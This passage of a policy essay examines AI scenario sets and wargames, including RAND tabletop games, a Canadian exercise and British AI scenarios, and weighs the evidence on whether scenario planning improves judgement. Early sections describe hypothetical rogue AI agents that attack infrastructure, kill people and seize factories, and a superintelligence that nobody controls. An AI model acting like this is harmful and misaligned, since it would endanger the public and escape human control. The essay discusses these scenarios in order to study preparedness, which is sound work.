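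In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis and a facilitator leads them through their aims and options. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players respond again. The facilitator then asks them to look back at their first response. Some groups also work backwards to what a government could have done before the crisis began. A notetaker records the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the response plans ("playbooks") they thought somebody should have written. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

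The Robot Insurgency game opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. Players in all four runs wanted to find out first, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks around the world. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and have begun to take over factories.

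The four-story grid tends to hide this problem because the planners rated each policy inside a story whose cause they already knew. A government in the first week of a crisis may not know which story it is in. The players therefore looked for steps that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

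They also doubted that the government could shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything. They didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they relied on a general list of critical sectors from the Department of Homeland Security. They wanted experts who could examine an unfamiliar AI model quickly, but noted that most such people work for private companies. Once they knew that the attacker was an AI, they had to guess its goals, because it didn't communicate with them.

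### Three reports, partly about the same games

Three of RAND's after-action reports from 2026 cover many more games than this. One is about losing control of AI, another is about Europe, and the third, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, is about economic and social disruption.

| Subject | Games | Period | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; Remote Control |
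| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Any game held in Europe or with a European scenario |
| Economy and society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society |

These add up to 69 games, but the reports probably count some of them more than once. Business and Civil Society appears in two of the reports, European Energy fits the description of the third, and the periods overlap. If RAND played each listed scenario at least once, the first report includes at least four games that the economic report leaves out, so the two can share at most 22. Together they would then cover at least 26 + 26 − 22 = 30 different games, which could include all 17 European games. The total is therefore between 30 and 69. If the same worry appears in all three reports, it may come from a single group of players.

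The economic report has the clearest list of what players found lacking. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond. They also expected the shortfall in income tax that came up in Rapid Boom, and worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist regulation. They found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI quickly could cause unrest at home and adopting it slowly could mean falling behind.

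RAND recommends that governments monitor the labour market in real time and authorise emergency spending in advance, for use when job losses pass a threshold. It also suggests pilot schemes for shorter working weeks and a universal basic income, and international agreements on taxing AI so that companies can't just move to wherever taxes are lowest. A minister could still decide when to release money that a parliament has approved in advance, so the threshold needn't be one of the automatic trip wires that Sarma and colleagues warned against.

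One problem that came up in games about quite different crises is that governments know too little about advanced AI unless the companies tell them. Robot Insurgency players thought they might need a partnership with AI companies to analyse the attacker, and the economic report recommends that governments learn to evaluate the most advanced systems themselves. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities among the things a government would need, along with better biological surveillance and intelligence. The reporting duty would help with this, though old test results would have been little use in the hospital game.

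European governments have tried the format with people closer to power. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European branch developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. Their seniority made them well placed to address the problem if they discovered that nobody had the power to act.

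### A Canadian exercise with five futures

In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day exercise in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people, including security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry, received a background paper and then discussed the futures in it, so the exercise was closer to a scenario workshop than to a game. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report the results in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

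The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of controllability and three possibilities for who leads (many developers, a few close rivals or one). They chose five scenarios for 2030 from the 30 resulting combinations.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Some of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than today's, but more reliable | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Remove rules that slow adoption; strengthen cyber defences |
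| Precarious Precipice | Beats people at many tasks, but isn't AGI | People depend on it too much, or a country falls behind | Agree international limits on its use in critical systems |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between those who control them | Build trust between rivals; limit AI in military decisions |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Tyranny | Stop any one faction from taking control of it |
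| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction | Be able to prevent anyone from building it until it is safe |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because governments neglect them. They think it highly unlikely that people could control superintelligence, but two of the five scenarios assume human control because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. This is a sensible use of an improbable scenario, because it lets officials see that even a controlled superintelligence could lead to war or tyranny.

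The set has a familiar gap, though, because AI is uncontrollable only in the scenario where it is also superintelligent. No scenario resembles Faulty Tools, in which AI progresses slowly and stays unsafe. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also leave out futures in which AI stays at the level of AGI, because they expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately. An official who doubts that superintelligence would come so soon has no scenario to plan with.

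The discussions raised points that weren't obvious from the combinations. Participants who considered AI Stall concluded that wider use of existing AI would transform national security even without further progress. Those who considered a superintelligence under American control named nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap became too large. Some thought even a false belief that a country was close to superintelligence could be enough to cause such a war. A government that announces rapid progress to attract investors might therefore also alarm its rivals.

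The report divides its advice into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter most in one. The first group includes retraining, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting AI incidents, and physical archives in case the internet has to be shut down. Planners would usually carry out the first group and only prepare the second, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may have to start on both now because there could be no time later. They add that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan.

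This is persuasive for emergency plans, which take few resources to write. It is less persuasive for conflicting bets, such as removing regulations to speed up the adoption of AI and limiting how much of society depends on it. A government could do some of each, for instance by making AI easier to use in offices and harder to use in nuclear command. But if it needed to slow adoption overall, it would have to decide which scenario it was more worried about.

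### Games about the race to build AI

Intelligence Rising covers a longer period than a single crisis. Players explore how AI might develop and choose strategies as they go. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes what the facilitators saw in the 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In those games, races to build AI were destabilising, international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and the interests of companies and their governments were hard to reconcile.

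These results agree with the story in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 of its own tabletop exercises to write the story, and it offers to run its exercise for other groups. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who worry about AI races designed the games and wrote the story. Readers would also need to know how all the exercises ended to tell whether *AI 2027* describes a typical game or an especially instructive one.

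Even a complete tally would have limited use for estimating the chance of a real agreement. Suppose that countries reached no lasting agreement in 43 games. If such agreements happened in 7% of games, the chance of seeing none would be 0.93^43, or about 4%, so the true rate would probably be below 7%. But that rate would apply only to that game's rules and players. If the designers made cheating a little harder to detect or gave the players another hour to negotiate, the rate could change a lot, while the chance of a real agreement stayed the same.

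### What the designers and players bring with them

The same problem affects the Day After games, though they make no claim about rates. According to RAND, advances in AGI outpace governance in each Infinite Potential scenario, so players who conclude that governance can't keep up are partly repeating the premise. Notetakers also look for capabilities and playbooks that players need, so nearly any discussion will produce a list of missing ones. Because the designers write the second turn in advance, players can't find out whether their first response would have worked.

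The choice of players matters too. RAND invited officials whose work touched on AI or national security, and others who had shown an interest in the subject. Across the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or other organisations, and 17 were current or former officials. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. They may have spotted real gaps, but their decisions are a poor guide to what a treasury secretary would do.

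None of these reports compares players with a similar group that didn't play, or varies one fact at a time, though games can be designed that way. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomised trial in early 2023, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. Players with at least ten years' experience in national security received different amounts of information about how far a rival power had adopted AI. RAND could do something similar with Robot Insurgency by telling half the groups at the start that an AI was responsible. If those groups chose much the same actions as the others, attribution would matter less than players thought.

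Smith and colleagues concede that they need many more runs of each scenario before they can judge which policies are best. They defend the games because governments will probably make much of their AGI policy in response to crises, and can prepare for a crisis without knowing how likely it is. They also wanted players from varied backgrounds, since nobody knows whose experience will matter. Girven, who works on the games at RAND, compares them to a feedback system and says that preparedness takes practice. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* accepts that games can't predict the future but points out that most analysts can't either. It describes games as useful for examining trade-offs and unlikely disasters, but criticises many of the American government's games as expensive, opaque and prone to exaggeration.

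This is a good defence when the aim is to find gaps. If no minister can legally order the hospitals to switch off their model, that gap exists whether the crisis has a 1% or a 50% chance of happening. One game is enough to raise the question, and a lawyer can check the answer the next day.

Deciding which gaps to fill is harder, because players don't have to pay for what they request. Some Robot Insurgency players wanted physical shutdown switches built into machines. That could be expensive across millions of robots and vehicles, and two of the groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. Before choosing between the switches and a more ordinary measure, such as paper records for hospitals, a government would need to estimate how likely such an attack is and how much damage the switches would prevent.

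The country could at least test cheaply whether a new plan helps. It could write a playbook for the hospital crisis and run the game with a dozen new groups, giving the playbook to half of them at random. If the groups with the playbook took just as long as the others to find someone who could switch the model off, the playbook would need more work.

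## Whether scenarios improve judgement and decisions

Planners think most people are too sure of one expected future, and that considering several contrasting futures makes them less sure. Forecasters, however, think several vivid stories lead people to believe too strongly in too many of them. Researchers have rarely tested either claim. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues found only three experiments in the literature on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all of them with students.

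No published experiment seems to have tested how a set of AI scenarios changes people's decisions. CSIS's randomised crisis games came fairly close, but they varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, not whether the players had worked with scenarios. The evidence therefore comes from other subjects, such as ports, fisheries and the future of Canada.

### Do scenarios make people less sure?

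One way to measure overconfidence is to ask people for ranges. Suppose an official gives ranges for ten quantities, such as next year's unemployment rate, and is 90% sure that each range contains the right answer. If about nine of them do, the official is well calibrated. If only five do, the ranges were too narrow, and wider ones would be an improvement up to a point. A range of 0% to 100% for unemployment would always contain the right answer, but it would be too wide to be useful.

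Paul Schoemaker provided the first experimental evidence for the planners' side in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). Business students chose a strategic issue and forecast related quantities, such as a company's profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after using scenarios. The study had no control group, so the students might have done the same after thinking about the question for longer. The widening also doesn't show whether the original ranges were too narrow.

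Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one bias to counter another. The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed story seem more likely than it is, which can help someone who had dismissed that future too quickly. Suppose the right probability for some disruption is 15%. A story that moves a manager from 2% to 12% improves their estimate, even if it persuaded them for a bad reason, but one that moves a manager from 15% to 40% makes the estimate worse. Planners and forecasters can therefore agree about how stories change people's estimates and still disagree about whether this helps, because they are thinking of readers with different starting beliefs.

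Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) got the opposite result with psychology undergraduates, who made 50-year forecasts of such things as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues point out that Kuhn and Sniezek, unlike Schoemaker, had a control group, and that Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects.

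The two experiments also measured different things. A student who has read about falling birth rates might widen a population forecast from "9 to 11 billion" to "8 to 12 billion" and still feel surer of it, because they can now give reasons. The width of a forecast and the stated confidence in it can therefore rise together, and a planner who reports only one may give the wrong impression.

### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

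Philip Tetlock tested the forecasters' objection on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *Mind Wide Open* that Tetlock had the experts imagine many possible futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, including Canada's break-up. The experts who were most open to new possibilities became confused, although scenario consultants claim that such exercises reduce overconfidence. According to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book, the probabilities these experts gave to the alternatives could add up to more than one, which is impossible if only one of the alternatives can happen.

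For example, suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that Canada will split within ten years and an 80% chance that it won't. She then writes one story in which Quebec wins a referendum, one in which the western provinces leave, and one in which a debt crisis breaks up the federation. She finds each fairly convincing and gives them 15%, 8% and 12%. Her estimate for a split is now 35%, but nothing in the exercise prompted her to lower the 80%, so her total is 115%. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect. The stories bring to mind reasons for a split that the words "Canada splits" did not, while the reasons for Canada staying together are no more vivid than before.

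Tetlock had divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the scenario exercises affected them more. Hedgehogs could dismiss a story that didn't fit their theory, while foxes could see how almost any story might come true. Many of the stories involved dramatic change, which mostly didn't happen, so the foxes' forecasts became less accurate. Scenario workshops may therefore do the most harm to the forecasts of the open-minded people who enjoy them most.

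The expert in the example can easily fix part of the problem by dividing each number by her total, which gives about 30% for a split and 70% for no split. Her probabilities now add up to 100%, but her estimate for a split is still higher than the 20% she started with. Whether the new estimate is better depends on whether the stories showed her a real possibility that she had overlooked.

Intelligence analysts are also prone to unpacking effects. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* found that making each analyst's probabilities consistent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging usually reduces error on its own, so only part of the improvement came from consistency. In the same experiment, analysts were no more accurate when they used analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which they list rival explanations and check the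 evidence against each. Listing more possibilities is therefore not enough to make people better at judging them.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

The best test of accuracy comes from the forecasting tournament that Tetlock's team entered for the American intelligence agencies. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team randomly gave volunteers scenario training, probability training or no training before the first year began in September 2011. Each course took about 45 minutes. Volunteers then worked alone, alone but able to see others' answers, or in teams, with about 177 people in each combination of training and working arrangement.

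Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The table shows Brier scores, averaged across the three working arrangements, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores are on the doubled scale, and lower is better.

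| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Overall, people with scenario training were significantly more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. Scenario training seems to have helped mainly in the first week, when it reduced the score by about 9%. By the middle weeks, people with scenario training scored almost the same as people with no training. Perhaps imagining more futures helps most when a question has just opened and there is little news about it, though differences this small could also be due to chance.

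This result is more compatible with Tetlock's earlier one than it seems. The scenario course included warnings against predicting too much change and against letting the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%, the mistakes his experts had made. The tournament therefore suggests that people can practise imagining futures without becoming less accurate, provided they also learn to keep their probabilities consistent. It is weaker evidence about ordinary scenario workshops, which last longer, usually avoid probabilities and concern events many years ahead, whereas the tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

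The organisers dropped scenario training in the second year to concentrate on what had worked best. Forecasters have since repeated their experiment, and Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of forecasting training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. Tetlock worked on both studies and has a stake in forecasting's success. But he and his colleagues assigned people at random and scored their forecasts against real events, and scenario planners have no comparable evidence for their method.

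### Experts with real investments to judge

Students and volunteers may not react to scenarios as senior managers do, so Phadnis and colleagues ran three field experiments with experts who were advising American transport agencies on real investments for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. A state transport department chose 16 investments for them to judge, and an ocean port chose 15.

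A few days before the workshop, each expert said which investments the agency should make and how confident they were. The researchers then gave each expert one of three or four scenarios, choosing at random within each type of organisation. The experts read their scenario, watched a video about it and discussed it with others who had the same one. Each expert then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. After lunch, all the groups compared their results. The experts answered the original questions again after working with one scenario and once more after seeing all of them.

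Average confidence hardly changed. At the port, experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 70% of cases after seeing all the scenarios, but their average confidence only went from 81.1% to 81.4% because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. The state department's results were similar. This counts against the claim that scenarios generally reduce confidence. Scenarios could still improve judgement by making overconfident experts less sure and underconfident ones more sure, but the average might not show it.

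The experts did change their advice. At the state department, they supported 80% of the investments they judged before the workshop and 73% afterwards. At the port, experts who changed their minds tended to move in the direction suggested by their group's single scenario. They became more favourable in 63% of cases when their group had found the investment useful in its scenario, compared with 31% when the group had found it wasteful. The questions were about what the agency should do in general, not just in that scenario, so advice about real spending depended partly on which scenario the researchers had happened to give each group.

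Phadnis and colleagues take this as evidence that scenarios can change experts' minds. It also supports critics' worry that readers of *AI 2027* will anchor on one story. The port's experts had a video and a group discussion as well as a text, so reading alone may have less effect. But an official who spends a morning on one AI scenario should probably look at a contrasting one before recommending anything.

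The experts were least likely to change the judgements they were already certain about. At the state department, they changed 36% of these judgements, compared with about 73% of the rest. That may be a problem for planners, who most want to reach people who are completely certain. But part of the gap comes from the scale. Someone who already supports an investment with the highest possible confidence can't become any more favourable, so their answers can't show the effect of an encouraging scenario.

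In the third experiment, 27 experts at a federal transport agency chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. Their four options ranged from specific projects to money the agency could spend later as needed.

| Strategy | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second option | 15% | 15% |
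| Third option | 12% | 23% |
| Money for that kind of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

Planners would hope for this effect, because flexible plans are easier to adapt when the future turns out differently. But the questionnaire told people which options were more flexible, and someone who had spent a day discussing uncertain futures could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. The statistical test also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treated the 351 answers as independent although each expert gave 13 of them. None of the three experiments had a control group that spent the day discussing the same investments without scenarios, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Conversation with well-informed colleagues might therefore have produced some of the same changes.

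### Better decisions, by whose standard?

Some experiments test whether scenario planning helps people choose better, which matters more to a minister than whether it makes them less sure. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) had 252 graduate management students use either scenario planning or more traditional planning tools. They tested for framing bias, which means choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, people may support a factory plan that "saves 90% of the jobs" but reject one that "cuts 10% of the jobs". Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than the traditional tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just spent time on an interesting exercise may well think they decided wisely.

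The reduction in framing bias is more convincing, because it doesn't rely on self-ratings and a preference that depends on wording is a mistake by almost any standard. Repeating this with AI policies would be useful. Officials could read that a reporting duty "catches 80% of dangerous systems" or "misses 20%", and researchers could check whether working through four AI futures reduces the effect of the wording.

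*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, weighing several goals under a lot of uncertainty. They explored many options with a computer tool that presented the future as either scenarios or forecasts. The two groups explored in similar ways, but those with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

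Whether caution is an improvement depends on how likely the worst futures are, as with the plans in the regret table. Suppose a low catch limit earns £6 million a year whatever happens, while a high limit earns £10 million if fish are plentiful and nothing if they aren't. Someone who has good reason to put the chance of plentiful fish at 90% and still picks the low limit gives up £3 million a year on average. Lempert helped to develop robust decision making, so it isn't surprising that he and his colleagues treat a robust choice as a good one, but a forecaster would want to know the probabilities before judging the choice.

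Much of the conflict between the experiments arises because researchers define success differently. Scenarios seem to make people more cautious and more willing to keep their options open. They can also make people worse at estimating how likely each future is, unless somebody checks the arithmetic. A government might use scenarios to find weak points in a plan, then have trained forecasters decide which of those weak points deserve money.

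### Do companies that use scenarios do better?

Experiments last hours or days, but companies use scenarios to improve results over years. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis looked for such improvements in two exploratory studies, reported in *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?* (2001). According to a summary by Phadnis and colleagues, scenario planning was associated with faster growth, higher returns on capital and higher profits. They add that stronger firms may simply be more likely to use scenarios.

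Rohrbeck and Kum dealt with part of this problem in *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (2018). They rated about 80 large firms in 2008 on how well their foresight work matched their needs, then looked at their results in 2015. Firms in more turbulent industries needed more foresight to count as prepared. The best-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown by 200% more, so if the average firm's value had risen by 30%, theirs would have risen by 90%.

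High profits in 2015 can't have caused good foresight in 2008, but good management in 2008 could have caused both. Suppose that foresight has no effect on profits, and that half of 100 firms are well run and earn 15% on their capital while the other half earn 9%. If 60% of the well-run firms and 20% of the others do foresight, the foresight group has 30 well-run firms and 10 badly run ones, and earns 13.5% on average. The firms without foresight earn 11%. The foresight group earns nearly a quarter more only because a larger share of its firms are well run.

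Rohrbeck and Kum also measured foresight as a whole, which includes scanning for new technologies and assigning people to act on the findings. Even if foresight caused the whole difference, scenarios might have contributed little to it.

Researchers could avoid the selection problem by offering free scenario work to a random half of the firms that wanted it. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested management advice in a similar way in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India and found that productivity rose by 17% in the first year. A similar trial of scenario planning would take longer, because a firm might wait years for the kind of shock that scenarios are supposed to prepare it for.

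Most of what people know about scenarios in organisations comes from case studies. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* argues that the literature is full of apparent success stories, which are extremely weak scientific evidence and show nothing about the method's limits. Consultants rarely publish their failures, and clients don't want them to. Shell's experience in 1973 is the best-known of these stories.

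*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) is a rare study that compares a successful exercise with one that failed. In the failed exercise, which Hodgkinson and Wright had described in 2002, a company's top managers were presented with futures in which their existing strategy wouldn't work, and they avoided the subject. Wack wanted scenarios to change how managers think, but this case suggests that a threatening scenario can also make them defensive. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but managers at an AI company might react the same way to futures in which their product causes a disaster.

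The evidence is also hard to combine, because people use "scenario planning" for very different activities. A two-day workshop on a grid has little in common with Shell's years of research into each oil producer's interests, so a fair test of one could be a poor guide to the other. *Types of Scenario Planning and Their Effectiveness* (Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette, 2023), a review of earlier reviews, sensibly considers the type of scenario work together with its effects.

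fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* compares the research behind forecasting by people, statistical prediction and foresight. It reports robust evidence for human forecasting. Part of the reason is that forecasts are easier to study. A tournament can score thousands of answers within a year, while a scenario exercise may influence one strategy whose results also depend on competitors, new laws and luck.

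### What is known about governments' AI scenarios

The UK Government says departments have widely used its first set of AI scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. It hopes the 2026 set will become a shared baseline for planning across government and lead to more robust policies. The demand shows that officials find the scenarios worth their time. But the foreword and summary of the new edition don't name a policy that a department changed because of the old one, and there seems to be no published evaluation of whether the scenarios led to such changes. The same appears to be true of the other AI scenario sets.

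An evaluation would have to separate the use of scenarios from their effect, because a department can use them without changing its decisions. One department might hold a workshop, find that its policy does acceptably well in all five futures and carry on as before. That could mean the policy was good, or that the officials rated it generously. Another might cite the scenarios in support of something it had already decided.

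A shared baseline also carries the risk that Drescher saw in shared software, because every department would miss whatever the five futures leave out.

The government could cheaply test whether the scenarios change how departments plan. Its foresight team already offers them briefings and workshops, and probably can't visit them all at once, so it could choose the order at random. Suppose 40 policy teams sign up. Each writes down its current plan, what would make it change that plan and how much it would spend on preparing for a surprise. Twenty teams then have the workshop immediately, and the other twenty wait six months. Just before the second group's workshop, all 40 write down their plans again. Independent readers who don't know which teams have had the workshop judge whose plans changed and whether they improved. Every team would still get a workshop, so none would lose much by taking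 part.

### A trial of scenarios and forecasts together

That study would show whether the workshops change plans, but not whether forecasts would work better. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning teams to get AI scenarios, forecasts, both or neither, and then comparing their plans. The teams that get neither would discuss the same decision for the same amount of time, which would separate the effect of the scenarios from the effect of spending a day thinking about the decision. Every team would also give probabilities for a list of events.

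The trial would need many teams. Suppose 40% of teams without scenarios write a plan that later proves adequate, and 60% of teams with them do. Researchers would need about 100 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Half of each group would also have forecasts, so the same teams could test the effect of forecasts. No government could spare 200 teams of senior officials, so most participants would probably be junior civil servants or students. Senior officials might react differently, as the transport experts' stubbornness about their most confident judgements suggests, so researchers could add a smaller number of senior teams to check.

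The probabilities would be simple to score, but the plans would be harder because all the teams would live through the same AI future. If progress stalled, the teams that had prepared least would look wisest, even if they had just been lucky. One remedy is to include many unrelated decisions, on subjects such as disease, energy and trade as well as AI, each with results due within about three years. A single surprise would then affect only a few scores.

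Three years is too short to answer many questions about advanced AI. For those, the researchers could have a separate group write a secret list of widely varying futures, with a probability for each, and draw several at random once the teams had submitted their plans. They could then calculate how each plan would have fared. If the people who wrote the scenarios also wrote the list, the teams with scenarios would have an unfair advantage. Such a trial could show whether scenarios help people plan for futures they haven't seen, but its results would depend on whether the list resembled what AI might really do.

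## Whether scenario sets have contained what happened

Scenario planners don't claim that any one of their stories will come true, so it is fairer to judge the whole set by whether what happened fell within the range it covered. The width of that range matters too, because a set wide enough to contain every outcome would always pass but provide no information.

Suppose planners write two sets of scenarios for unemployment in 2030. The narrow set runs from 4% to 6% and the wide one from 2% to 20%. If unemployment turns out to be 9%, only the wide set contains it, but a ministry could hardly have planned for everything between 2% and 20%.

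Robert Winkler's *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Interval Estimation* (1972) scores a range by its width plus a penalty if the result falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, the penalty is ten times the distance from the result to the nearest end of the range.

| Unemployment in 2030 | Narrow set (4% to 6%) | Wide set (2% to 20%) |
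|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 18 |
| 9% | 2 + 10 × 3 = 32 | 18 |

If the narrow set missed this badly one time in five and contained the result the other four times, its score would average 8 and easily beat the wide set's. But to use the score, planners have to say how often they expect the result to fall inside their range, and most won't.

A scenario set can also include each outcome separately but miss the combination. The first British AI set, for example, included open models and safe AI, but not in the same scenario.

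### Emissions and world politics

The emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2000 are easy to check because they contain numbers. The six that the panel picked from the 40 as illustrations started from 6.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year from fossil fuels and industry in 2000, and ranged from 8.0 to 9.7 billion for 2010. *Rapid growth in CO2 emissions after the 2008–2009 global financial crisis* (Peters et al., 2012) put the 2010 figure at 9.1 billion, which is within the range. That is a respectable result, because the range would have missed if emissions had stayed flat or grown by half.

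A few years earlier, emissions had seemed to be growing faster than the same scenarios allowed. In *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions* (2007), Raupach and colleagues found that emissions had grown by more than 3% a year from 2000 to 2004, faster than in the most fossil-fuel-intensive scenarios. Manning and colleagues replied in *Misrepresentation of the IPCC CO2 emission scenarios* (2010) that some comparisons had used averages across groups of scenarios, and that emissions were within the range of the individual ones. Averaging narrows a range, and growth over a few years can look extreme even when total emissions don't. Anyone checking a scenario set should therefore choose the measure before knowing the result.

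Pedersen and colleagues (2021) compared four generations of the panel's scenarios with actual emissions since 1990, in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports*. Emissions had stayed fairly close to the medium scenarios in each generation. The scenarios were less accurate on renewable and nuclear energy, so a set can contain the right total while getting some of its causes wrong. Accuracy in the early decades is also weak evidence about later ones. The six illustrative scenarios project emissions of about 4 to 30 billion tonnes for 2100, and the dispute over RCP8.5 was mostly about the late part of the century.

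Geopolitical scenarios are harder to check. The US National Intelligence Council has published *Global Trends* every few years since 1997, and commissioned outside reviewers to read the first four editions. According to *Global Trends 2030* (2012), they found that the earlier editions got the direction of change right, with China rising and Russia declining, but tended to underestimate its speed. Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, in *Trending Upward* (2012), complained that much of the series was too vague to be judged right or wrong.

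The 2017 edition had a more specific success. One of its three scenarios included a pandemic in 2023 that cut travel and slowed world trade, and Covid-19 arrived in 2020. A government that responded to the scenario by stockpiling masks immediately would have benefited, but preparing in time for 2023 would have been too late.

### Two British editions, less than three years apart

British officials wrote their first AI scenarios in late 2023. An annex to the UK Government's June 2026 edition pairs those scenarios with the new ones. The table adds the score changes that the annex leaves out. Officials renamed "safety" to "security" and "use" to "adoption", but this section uses the older names.

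| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Changes in score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Open access 1 to 3, use 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Capability 4 to 3, safety 5 to 4, use 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Open access 1 to 2, safety 4 to 1, use 5 to 4, cooperation 2 to 1 |
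| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | |
| None | Augmented Growth | New |

(For Slow Burn, the annex gives an access score of 2, but the scenario itself gives 3.)

The officials kept most of the themes but rewrote all the text. They also changed the capability scale, so a lower score in the new edition doesn't necessarily mean less capable AI. In the earlier edition, "Wild West" scored 3, and its AI could clone voices, make long videos and write text that nobody could identify as artificial. In the new edition, "Open Frontier" scores only 1, but its AI writes nearly all code and can run cyberattacks that last for weeks.

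AI has already surpassed the least advanced of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030. In that scenario, AI Disappoints, systems struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close human oversight, and only organisations that have overcome practical obstacles use semi-autonomous agents. By June 2026, the UK Government was describing existing AI as highly autonomous and better than experts in certain fields.

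In Slow Burn, the new bottom of the scale, AI is well beyond the systems of 2026. It handles well-defined tasks as well as a competent human assistant and can learn to a limited degree while in use.

The first edition also listed turning points for 2025, which can now be checked, mostly against the evidence in the second.

| 2023 scenario | Turning point expected in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
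| AI Disappoints | Investors pull out and cause a brief financial crisis | Wrong: the largest technology firms' capital spending more than doubled from 2023 to 2025 |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states sell cheap, capable AI abroad | Broadly right: China took the lead in open models after DeepSeek's release that January |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A new design ends fears that progress is near its limit | Partly right: the gains came from training models to reason before they answer |
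| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems | Wrong: the leading companies kept building general ones |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | War disrupts chip supplies, and open developers learn to manage with less | Half right: DeepSeek trained its model cheaply, without such a war |

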